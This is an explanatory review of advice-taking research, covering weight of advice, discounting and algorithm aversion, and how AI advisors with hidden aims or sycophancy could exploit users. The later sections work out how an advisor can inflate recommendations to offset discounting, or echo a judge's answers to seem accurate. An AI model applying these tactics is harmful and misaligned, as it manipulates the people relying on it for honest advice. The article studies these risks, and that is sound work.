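# How trusted AI advisors could exploit the ways people take advice

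## How researchers measure advice-taking, and what counts as exploiting it

People take advice when they let someone else's estimate, recommendation or argument influence a decision that remains their own. Patients take advice from doctors, investors take it from brokers, and many people now take it from AI assistants. Researchers call the person who makes the decision the judge, and the person or system that gives the advice the advisor. Judges can seldom check advice directly, because people who can check it rarely need it. They rely instead on cues, such as how sure the advisor sounds, how expert it seems, whether it agrees with them and how its earlier advice turned out.

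Many AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to users. These models can produce most of the usual signs of good advice whether or not the advice is good. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users can mistake citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing for reliability. This would be a problem even if every assistant served only its user, and it is worse if some do not. How much worse depends largely on how people weigh advice, which psychologists have measured since the 1990s with one basic experiment.

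### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* to study decisions where one person advises and another decides and answers for the result, as with a consultant and a manager. Earlier research did not fit such cases. As Treffenstädt (2017) recounts in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, research on groups had mostly looked at equal partners, while research on individual decisions left out interaction with other people.

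Yaniv (2004) ran a version of this in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions on a computer about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each question, they gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true date with 95% probability. They learned only afterward that there was a second round, in which they saw each question again with their own earlier answer and an estimate from an advisor identified only by a letter. The computer drew this advice at random from 50 estimates that other students had given in an earlier study. The students then gave a final answer to each question and earned one shekel, about 30 US cents at the time, for each final answer with a smaller than average error.

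The design depends on the first estimate, because without it a final answer close to the advice could mean either that the judge moved a long way or that the judge already thought much the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes this point about people who see a computer model's predictions. The payment gives judges a reason to use the advice as well as they can. Yaniv also withheld the correct answers throughout, so the students had no outcome feedback, meaning they could not score the advice against the truth. Other experiments provide this feedback, and the difference matters a good deal.

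Judges also take advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people dislike rejecting help altogether. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to share responsibility. A measured shift towards advice can therefore reflect politeness and self-protection as well as belief in the advice.

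The laboratory setting also leaves out much of how people ordinarily take advice. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies, most of them laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the judge and the advisor are strangers who have no history and don't expect to meet again, the judge can't choose whether to receive advice, and the session takes minutes. Treffenstädt notes that in many studies the advice is just a series of computer-generated numbers or answers left over from earlier experiments, so the advisor cannot react to anything the judge does. This helps researchers isolate one cue, because they can change the advisor's apparent expertise and hold everything else constant. But it makes the studies less informative about AI assistants, which can read the judge's objections and answer them.

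### The weight of advice

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first guesses 100, hears 160 from the advisor and settles on 124. The judge has moved 24 of a possible 60, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it fully has a weight of 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, express the same relation by writing the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate, which here is 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 100 = 124.

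Averages in these experiments tend to be near 0.3, but very different behaviour can produce the same average. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, a judge may decline the advice, adopt it whole or compromise. If three judges in ten adopt the advice and seven decline it, the average is 0.3, as it is when all ten move 30% of the way towards it. The difference matters when the advice is bad, because three judges in the first group have adopted it whole.

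The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers can drop those cases, but agreement can still affect people. Experiments in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found that advice that agrees with a person's first opinion can make overconfidence worse. The judge may grow more confident in an estimate without changing it, and the weight of advice doesn't measure that. It would therefore miss most of the influence of an advisor that mostly tells people they are right.

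The weight also tells us little when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate. A judge who starts at 100, hears 102 and answers 105 gets a weight of 2.5. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), one of the summaries comparing AI and human advisors keeps only the rounds where the advice and first estimate differ by at least five units, and sets ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This capping is common, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it can pull the mean towards the centre. It also makes judges who move away from the advice look as if they ignored it, because their negative weights become 0.

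Rosbach and colleagues discuss a variant that uses absolute distances, so it always stays between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the change. If the judge in the example reacts against the advice of 160 and drops from 100 to 76, the variant gives 24 / (84 + 24), or about 0.22, which makes rejection of the advice look like mild acceptance. These problems matter little for simple numerical questions. In Yaniv's first study, over 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

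### Choices, confidence and conversation

Much advice is about choosing between options, such as two treatments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) presents two simple measures for these cases. The agreement fraction is how often the final decision matches the advice. The switch fraction is how often judges change their first decision after seeing the advice. The agreement fraction is easier to collect, but it is also easier to misread because it includes judges who already preferred the recommended option and may not have been influenced by the advice.

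Measuring confidence captures some changes that counting switched answers misses. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for Advisor Agreement and Accuracy*, had people judge whether an event came before or after a given date by marking one of two bars, one for each answer, with a higher mark for greater confidence. Someone who goes from barely "before" to certainly "before" has not switched answers, but their mark moves up the bar.

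When researchers instruct an advisor to promote an option, they can use a blunter measure. They compare the share of people who choose that option with the share in a group whose advisor had no such instruction. People don't have to give an answer before getting advice, and the measure works after a long chat as well as a short one. It is also the figure that a company behind the advisor would watch. However, researchers can't tell from it which part of the conversation influenced people's choices.

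The older measures are hardest to apply to conversation. Yaniv noted in 2004 that verbal advice does not lend itself to this kind of weighting. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chat has no single moment at which advice arrives, and that a reply can be partly right. A reply can also change how users frame a question before they have formed any view that could count as a first estimate. They ask whether someone who accepts a model's argument for one option but then chooses the other has relied on the model.

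Their suggestions include comparing users' drafts with their final texts, tracking influence turn by turn, and recording whether users click through to sources. At the time of their review, there were few studies of reliance on language models, and in most of them people judged whether factual statements were true or false. There is less evidence from open-ended chats, and it is harder to compare with thirty years of research on numerical estimates.

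### When following advice is a mistake

Giving advice a high weight can be sensible. Someone who knows nothing about tax and adopts a competent accountant's figure is right to give it a weight of 1. Over-reliance means following advice more than its quality warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. Identifying either requires a standard that is independent of the judge's own opinion.

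In Yaniv's sample question, a judge first guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the advisor says 1830. It opened in 1869, so the judge should ideally move 36 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.48. A judge who adopted the advice entirely would be off by 39 years, slightly worse than the 36 years for one who ignored it. Yaniv did the same calculation across the first study and found that the best average weight was 0.44. The students gave advice a weight of only 0.27, so they relied on it too little on that task.

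For a choice with one right answer, the informative cases are those in which the judge and the advisor start out on different sides:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The judge rightly holds firm |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The judge rightly changes |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome when the judge and the AI already agree. But about ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed counted any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the judge had held that answer from the start. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore measure different things.

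The table can also count a sensible policy as over-reliance. A judge who always follows an advisor that is right nine times in ten will be wrong one time in ten, and the table counts that error as over-reliance even though always following the advice may have been the best policy available. The table does identify real harm in individual cases, which can occur even when the advice helps overall. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong AI guidance overturned a correct assessment.

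*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people answering questions together with AI systems. Overall, wrong advice misled people in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance), and they missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct advice. But over-reliance rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Unlike an advisor that merely makes mistakes, one with something to gain could save its bad advice for the moments when people are most likely to follow it, so error rates from well-meant advice may understate how often it could mislead them.

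### Hidden aims, manipulation and exploitation

An advisor has a hidden aim when a goal the judge does not know about shapes the advice. A machine has an aim in this sense if its replies consistently favour some result, whether or not it has desires or awareness.

Such an aim can come from misuse or misalignment. A misused assistant is one that somebody has directed to serve their own interests at the user's expense, as when a shop tells its assistant to recommend whatever carries the highest margin. A misaligned assistant pursues aims, acquired in training, that neither its developers nor its users intended. Sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what users think or do beyond what the facts support, can arise this way if training rewards replies that please. The user may see identical advice in both cases, but an investigator will find different evidence. Misuse involves a person who gave an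 instruction and usually leaves some trace of it, whereas with misalignment there may be no instruction to find and nobody who knows about the aim.

Trying to change someone's mind is not wrong in itself. Persuasion is open when the advisor offers reasons the judge can examine and does not disguise what it is arguing for. A campaigner who asks for a donation and explains what the money buys is persuading openly. Manipulation works by misdirecting the judge's assessment, for instance through invented certainty, a concealed interest, or a selection of true facts that omits the one that matters. A rough test is whether the judge would still be influenced after learning how the influence worked. The test is imperfect, and selective truth is hard to classify because every advisor has to leave something out.

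Yaniv drew a related contrast between someone who sends a message to move others in a preferred direction and someone who seeks advice to make a better decision. When an AI advisor has a hidden aim, the user thinks they are getting advice that will help them decide better, while the advisor is steering them toward that aim.

A cue helps the judge only while it tracks accuracy or goodwill. An advisor exploits a cue, in the sense used here, by producing it without the accuracy or goodwill, in order to serve an aim other than the judge's. An advisor who is sincerely confident and wrong has misled the judge but has not exploited the cue.

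Agreement can be a sign that an advisor is accurate, but it is misleading when the advisor copies the person it advises. Jaquiery and Yeung explain that when two people judge independently and do better than chance, agreement is evidence of accuracy, because both tend towards the correct answer. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of two-option questions. An independent advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with the judge on 66% of them (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), while one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The judge can therefore tell which advisor is better without ever seeing a correct answer. But an advisor that reads the judge's answer and repeats it will agree every time, so it will seem the best of the three even though it is only as accurate as the judge.

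Discounting advice does not necessarily protect the judge, either. If an advisor wants a final figure of 124 from someone who starts at 100 and moves 40% of the way toward the advice, it can recommend 160. If the judge moves only 30% of the way, it can recommend 180. This trick is limited because judges can give advice less weight the further it is from their own view. Yaniv found that pattern consistently among the more knowledgeable judges, and much less regularly among those who knew less.

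## How far people move towards advice, and why they hold back

Like Yaniv's students, people in advice experiments usually give advice too little weight and their own estimates too much. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Researchers usually treat it as a mistake, because people with decent advisors would do better if they listened more. But someone who discounts all advice also discounts bad advice, so how much the habit harms them depends on who is advising.

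### How far people move

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) compares its findings with a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people in the meta-analysis moved 39% of the way towards the advice. That is more than the 20–30% reported in earlier reviews, but less than the 50% that would be best if the person and the advisor were equally accurate and their errors were independent. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies in which people moved only a little were missing from the published record, so the true average may be lower.

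Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, though few of the studies included children or people over 65. The experimenters' description of the advisor mattered most. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisors described as low in quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those described as high in quality. An expert usually deserves more than half the weight, so people probably discounted even the advisors they had reason to think were good. A poor description reduced an advisor's influence very little compared with a neutral one, and Bailey and colleagues treat the 32% and the 37% as much the same.

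These figures reflect how the advice was described to people, which may not match how accurate it was. Bailey and colleagues could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effects, so the pooled data can't show how well people tell good advice from bad when nobody labels it for them.

An average of 39% is also a poor guide to what any one person will do. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 experiments, sorting them by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal between people and between studies, and in some experiments people declined advice more often than they compromised.

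Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that contestants on a Norwegian television game show did not discount advice. The contestants estimate things like how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and can win up to about $10,000. At three points of their choosing, they can ask for an estimate from family and friends, from celebrities in the studio, or from the app users in their home town, whose answers the show averages. Across 147 pieces of advice, the average weight was 0.58. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimated the chance of cancer in hypothetical patients and gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.54.

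The game show has only 49 contestants and nobody assigned them to conditions, so it is hard to say why they listened more. It may have been because they had asked for the advice, the questions were hard, the audience was watching, or a home-town average could combine hundreds of guesses. Their estimates also improved little after the advice. Still, people who consult an AI assistant have usually asked for its help, often with something they find difficult. In those respects they are more like the contestants than like students given a stranger's guess about a historical date.

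### Weights that respond too little to quality

If people discount advice only because they are reasonably unsure how good the advisor is, the discounting should fade once they know that the advisor is good. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 89 people and seven artificial advisors. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, judged which way the dots were drifting and said how sure they were. They then saw an advisor's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the right one. They did this 54 times with each advisor, so they had plenty of chances to learn how good it was.

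In the first experiment, people gave advice an average weight of 0.36. The weight stayed below 0.5 even for an advisor that was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. That advisor's help raised people's accuracy by 16 points but left them 6 points below the advisor, so they would have done better by copying every answer. The researchers calculated that people could have gained another 12 points by making the best use of everything they knew.

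In the second experiment, the researchers told participants at the start of each block how accurate they and the advisor were. This hardly helped. The average weight participants gave to advice was 0.35, and with the most accurate advisor they still fell 10 points short of the best achievable accuracy. They gave better advisors more weight, but the adjustment was too small. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a University of Milano-Bicocca statement about the study, compares this to accepting that an expert generally knows more but deciding a little too often that the current case is an exception.

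People also differ in how well they use advice. The one-third of participants whose weights were closest to the best ones gained 13 points from advice on average. The one-third whose weights were furthest from the best gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisors and lost 4 points with the least accurate one.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found a similar rigidity when the value of people's own knowledge changed from case to case. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They should have departed from the algorithm in those cases and followed it closely in the others. Instead they tended to mix their own prediction with the algorithm's in roughly the same proportions throughout, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%.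 In a second experiment, people who could see which information the algorithm used had 25% lower prediction error, so part of the difficulty is not knowing what information the advice already takes into account.

The same habit can therefore make people rely on advice too little or too much. Someone who always moves 40% towards the advice moves too little when the advisor is right and they are guessing, and too far when they know something that should have decided the question.

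### Why people hold back

One explanation for why people hold back is that they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Someone who dates a bridge to 1890 may remember an old photograph, while the advisor gives them only a date, 1920. Yaniv and Milyavsky give this explanation in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*. It fits the finding that people who know little about a question take more advice, since they have fewer reasons of their own to recall.

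An experiment by Soll and Mannes (2011), which Jaquiery (2021) discusses in an Oxford thesis, counts against the idea that people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them. Soll and Mannes collected people's estimates and later showed them beside an advisor's. On some questions they secretly swapped the labels, so the advisor's number appeared as the participant's own. People gave more weight to whichever number was labelled as theirs. If they had been relying on their reasons, they should have found their real estimate more convincing under either label. They may have forgotten some of those reasons by then, but the result suggests that people favour an answer partly because they think it is theirs.

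People may also overrate themselves. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculated how this would affect a judge who otherwise weighs advice perfectly. They measure relative ability as the ratio of the judge's and advisor's error variances. If the advisor's errors have a quarter of the judge's variance, the advice deserves a weight of 0.8. A judge who overrates their own relative ability threefold would give it a weight of 0.57, and the weight would fall to 0.4 only if they overrated their ability sixfold.

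Zonca and colleagues found that people discounted advice even though, on average, they rated their advisors about as accurate as themselves. Participants guessed that they were right 55% of the time and their advisors 56%, both about ten points too high. They continued to discount the advice after the researchers told them the true figures.

People are also less likely to overrate themselves on hard tasks, where they tend to think that others are doing better. This may be one reason they take more advice on difficult questions. Bailey and colleagues found that when experimenters did not state an advisor's quality, people moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as how a share price will move. The answers to uncertain or subjective questions often take time to emerge or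 are open to dispute, so people may be more open to advice when it is harder to check.

The remaining explanation is that people are wary of advisors. An advisor may be careless, because only the judge lives with the result, or may have interests of its own. Wariness can't have been a reasoned response to the advisors in Zonca and colleagues' experiments, which were openly artificial, had no apparent motive to mislead and showed their accuracy on every trial. It could still be a habit that people bring from elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether such a habit is useful. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, describe what we learn from other people as reliable and easy to get, and neglecting it as waste. Jaquiery argues that neglecting it may be worthwhile, despite the information lost, when some advisors mislead.

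### Advice far from the first estimate

People tend to give advice less weight when it is far from their own opinion, which psychologists call the distance effect. Yaniv and Milyavsky recount an experiment in which Bochner and Insko (1966) gave people a message recommending a number of hours of sleep a night, from eight down to none. As the recommendation grew more extreme, people moved a smaller share of the way towards it, thought of more counterarguments and disparaged its source.

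To study how people use conflicting advice, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students for the dates of historical events, showed each student two, four or eight estimates from other students, and let them revise their answers. The students kept their first answers 38–40% of the time, although fewer than 5% of those answers were correct. When students saw four or eight estimates, the rules that best matched their final answers dropped the one or two estimates furthest from the student's own and averaged the rest. The researchers call this egocentric trimming.

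Trimming can be a good idea, because extreme estimates are often wrong. But people judge how extreme an estimate is by its distance from their own first guess, so a student whose first guess was far off would throw out the estimates nearest the truth. When Yaniv and Milyavsky instead dropped the estimates furthest from the group's consensus, the averages were more accurate than the students' own revisions. Advice still cut the students' average error by 27–33%, but they missed a good part of the improvement available.

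In a second experiment with 75 people, the researchers created two pieces of advice for each question, one near the participant's first answer and one three times as far away. The best single predictor of a person's final answers was their own first estimate in 71% of cases, the near advice in 28% and the far advice in 1%. People who knew more about the subject stuck more closely to their own answers and paid less attention to the distant advice.

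Advice very close to a person's first estimate may also have less effect. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed experiments in which people estimated distances between European capitals, and found that they gave less weight to advice that was either very near their first estimate or very far from it. An advisor trying to shift someone's answer would then do best with advice between those extremes.

### What discounting costs, and what it saves

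How much weight a judge should give to advice depends on the size of both parties' errors. Suppose the judge's first estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σj. The advisor's estimate has a random error with standard deviation σa, plus a constant bias b that makes it too high or too low. The bias might come from a hidden aim, as when an assistant overstates a used car's value because the seller is paying for the assistant.

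If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, and the two random errors are independent, the mean squared error of the final estimate is:

mean squared error = (1 − w)² σj² + w² (σa² + b²)

The first term is what remains of the judge's own error, and it shrinks as w rises. The second is what the judge takes on from the advisor, and it grows. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

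w* = σj² / (σj² + σa² + b²)

Bednarik and Schultze derive this weight for unbiased advisors (b = 0), and the bias term is a simple extension of their result. When both parties are equally good and unbiased, w* is 0.5.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let σj be 20 and σa be 10, so that the advisor's random errors are half the size of the judge's. If the advisor is honest and unbiased, w* is 400 / 500, or 0.8. If its advice is always 40 too high, w* falls to 400 / 2,100, or about 0.19. The mean squared errors at three weights are:

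| Weight on advice | Unbiased advisor (b = 0) | Biased advisor (b = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 416 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1,104 |

With the unbiased advisor, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.4, close to the average in the meta-analysis, has twice the error of one who gives it 0.8. With the biased advisor, the first judge's error is slightly larger than it would have been without advice, and the second judge's is nearly three times as large.

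A judge who knew about the bias could subtract 40 and go back to a weight of 0.8. Discounting is useful when the judge can't tell whether the advisor is biased. In this example, a weight of 0.8 gives a smaller average squared error than 0.4 if fewer than about one in ten advisors are biased, and a larger one if more are. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but it can be low because squaring the errors makes a few large ones count for a lot.

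Averaging also helps less when errors are correlated. If two equally good estimators each have a mean squared error of 400, averaging their answers reduces it to 200 when their errors are unrelated, but only to 300 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. People seem to overlook this. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also failed to allow for the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew.

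### Wariness in simulations and experiments

Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* uses computer simulations to test whether discounting advice could become established in a population because it is advantageous. Each simulated population has 1,000 agents that estimate a number, receive another agent's estimate and combine the two using a fixed weight. After 60 decisions, the more accurate agents are more likely to reproduce and pass on their weights, with occasional small mutations. Agents get no feedback and can't tell one advisor from another. Each simulation runs for 100 generations.

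When all advice was honest, populations in the longer runs settled on giving advice and their own judgement equal weight. When advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth, the populations evolved to discount advice. Misleading advice on fewer than one decision in a hundred was enough to bring the weight of advice down to 0.2–0.3, about what many laboratory studies find. Most agents never met a misleading advisor, but the few that did suffered large losses if they were trusting.

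The direction of this result is more dependable than its size. By the formula above, misleading advice as rare and as extreme as Jaquiery describes would lower the best weight to give an equal's advice only from 0.5 to about 0.47. Jaquiery also notes that the agents never consider whether advice is plausible, that less blatant deception would have to be more common to have the same effect, and that the outcome depends on the rule for reproduction. Discounting also evolved without deception, when advice was a little noisier than the agents' own estimates or when agents expressed confidence on different scales. The simulations therefore show only that wariness could explain discounting.

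In another chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether real people adjust to the risk of being misled. Participants estimated when historical events happened, with help from two advisors. Jaquiery told them that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to steer them away from the correct answer. In fact, a computer generated both advisors' estimates in the same way. Before giving each final answer, participants rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive.

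They were more suspicious of the advisor with the bad label. Even when they rated its advice as honest, they gave it an average weight of only 0.48, compared with 0.67 for advice they rated as honest from the supposedly honest advisor. Only 17 people remained in the analysis, but a second experiment with 46 people, who met a new advisor on every question, gave a similar result (0.44 against 0.55). These participants almost ignored advice they rated as deceptive, giving it a weight of 0.06.

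These people could protect themselves because someone had warned them, but the warning was false, so they discounted good advice. An advisor with a hidden aim comes without a warning, so the judge has to rely on their general caution about advice, the plausibility of each answer, or what they have learned from earlier results.

Once people trusted an advisor, judging whether its advice was plausible gave them little protection. In the first experiment, when participants rated advice from the supposedly honest advisor as honest, they moved about 0.94 of a year further for every extra year between the advice and their own estimate. They took a large disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Jaquiery points out that the task was hard, which tends to make people take more advice, and other studies find that people discount even trusted advisors' advice somewhat. But the tendency to discount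 advice that is far from one's own estimate may be weakest with the advisors who could do the most damage.

### Exaggerating to offset discounting

The calculation with a biased advisor assumed that the bias stays the same however people respond to it. But an advisor can exaggerate to offset discounting, and the right amount follows from the judge's first estimate and usual weight:

advice = first estimate + (target − first estimate) / weight

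Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge who usually gives advice a weight of 0.4 is ready to pay 100 for something, and the advisor wants them to pay 130. The advisor can get this result by recommending 175 (100 + 30 / 0.4), and the judge may feel that they résisted the advice. The more consistent people's weights are, as in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, the more easily an advisor can compensate for them.

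The distance effect limits this. Suppose the judge's weight is 0.6 for advice right beside the first estimate and falls by 0.04 for every ten units of distance. The results would be:

| Advice | Weight | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.4 | 120 |
| 175 | 0.3 | 122.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 120 |

The advisor can move this judge at most 22.5 units, to 122.5, so the judge never reaches 130. Advice above 175 moves them less. In a conversation, the advisor might try again from 122.5, but we can't tell from an experiment with a single round of advice whether the judge would move a second time.

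Exaggeration is also less precise than the formula suggests, because many people don't compromise. If four judges in ten adopt the advice of 175 and the other six stay at 100, the average final estimate is the 130 the advisor was aiming for, but four people are willing to pay 45 more than that and six are willing to pay 30 less. A seller who cares about average revenue may be content with that result. An advisor trying to bring one person to a specific figure would need to know how that person treats advice.

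Advisors can also have good reasons to allow for discounting. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026) study algorithms that advise people who follow recommendations only some of the time, and argue that the best recommendation may differ from the best decision. Similarly, a doctor who expects a patient to do half the exercise prescribed might prescribe twice as much as the patient needs. The arithmetic is the same as in the buyer example, but the doctor is aiming at something the patient also wants.

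## Whether people give more weight to AI advice than to human advice

People discount most advice, but they may discount it more or less when it comes from a machine. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Psychologists have found both. The two best-known papers on the subject appeared four years apart, before chat assistants were in common use. Their results are mostly compatible, although their titles seem to contradict each other.

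### Giving up on algorithms after seeing them err

By the 2010s, researchers had decades of evidence that statistical formulas usually predict better than people do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. They wanted to know why people still so often chose human forecasters, and suspected that people forgive human mistakes more easily than mistakes by formulas. For example, a driver who picks a slow route will keep trusting their own judgment, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same mistake.

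Nearly 2,400 people took part in five studies. In three of them, participants used real application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In the first study, one group saw the model's results for 15 students, another made forecasts and saw their own results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

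In every study, people made larger errors than the model, by 15–29% in forecasts about students and 90–97% in forecasts about airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even for people who had watched the model outperform them, although in one study the difference for that group could have been chance. Seeing the human forecasts, which usually had larger errors, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

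People thought the model was more likely than a human to be perfect, so a desire for a perfect answer does not seem to explain why they chose the human. In the largest study, among participants who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

High expectations may have made the disappointment worse. In that study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which is a reason to forgive a person's mistakes but not a formula's. A chat assistant can apologise, accept a correction and immediately give a better answer, so people may judge it less harshly than Dietvorst and colleagues' participants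 judged a fixed model.

Algorithm aversion of this kind gives people little protection against an advisor with a hidden aim. It depends on seeing the algorithm's errors, which these participants could do because they learned the true result after each practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. The aversion also cost these participants money, because the model they abandoned had no hidden aim and forecast better than they did.

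### What the word "algorithm" does to the weight of advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor design. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, and only its described source varied. The researchers could describe the advice as coming from either people or an algorithm without lying, because it was an average of other people's estimates, which combines human opinions using a very simple algorithm.

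In the first experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true figure was 164) and guessed again. Other participants predicted where songs would appear in the American music chart, or how attractive and entertaining one stranger would find another. The weight of advice was higher under the algorithm label each time:

| Task | People | Algorithm label | Human label |
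|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight from a photograph, second sample | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The label also affected people's confidence in their answers. In the first experiment, confidence rose by about nine points out of 100 when the advice was attributed to "an algorithm" and by between four and five when the same advice was attributed to other people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the romance experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give human advice more weight.

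The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% picked the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

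The extra weight given to algorithmic advice also disappeared among experts. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 members of the public made the photograph estimate and three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by a given date. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted advice whether it was labeled as algorithmic or human. So when the advice was labeled as algorithmic, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Discounting advice could have helped them if the advisor had been dishonest.

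Nobody in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake, which largely reconciles the two papers. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model's results also either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm until they see it fail.

People can give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's and still give the algorithm too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34, so the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

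The human advisors in these experiments were also mostly anonymous members of the public, which made them weak competition for an algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. People may therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's guess, but not to a professional's advice.

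### When people prefer the machine

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person at the task and think the task does not call for personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer a human.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist painted a picture. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even where it does as well as a person, because they want someone to take account of their particular case. A recruiter may also regard using software to sort CVs as impersonal work, while the applicants regard it as very personal.

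Qin and colleagues measure these preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held, and 0.50 in favour of humans otherwise. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person judging the AI would respond more favourably than a random person judging the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. These preferences are noticeable, but many people have the opposite preference.

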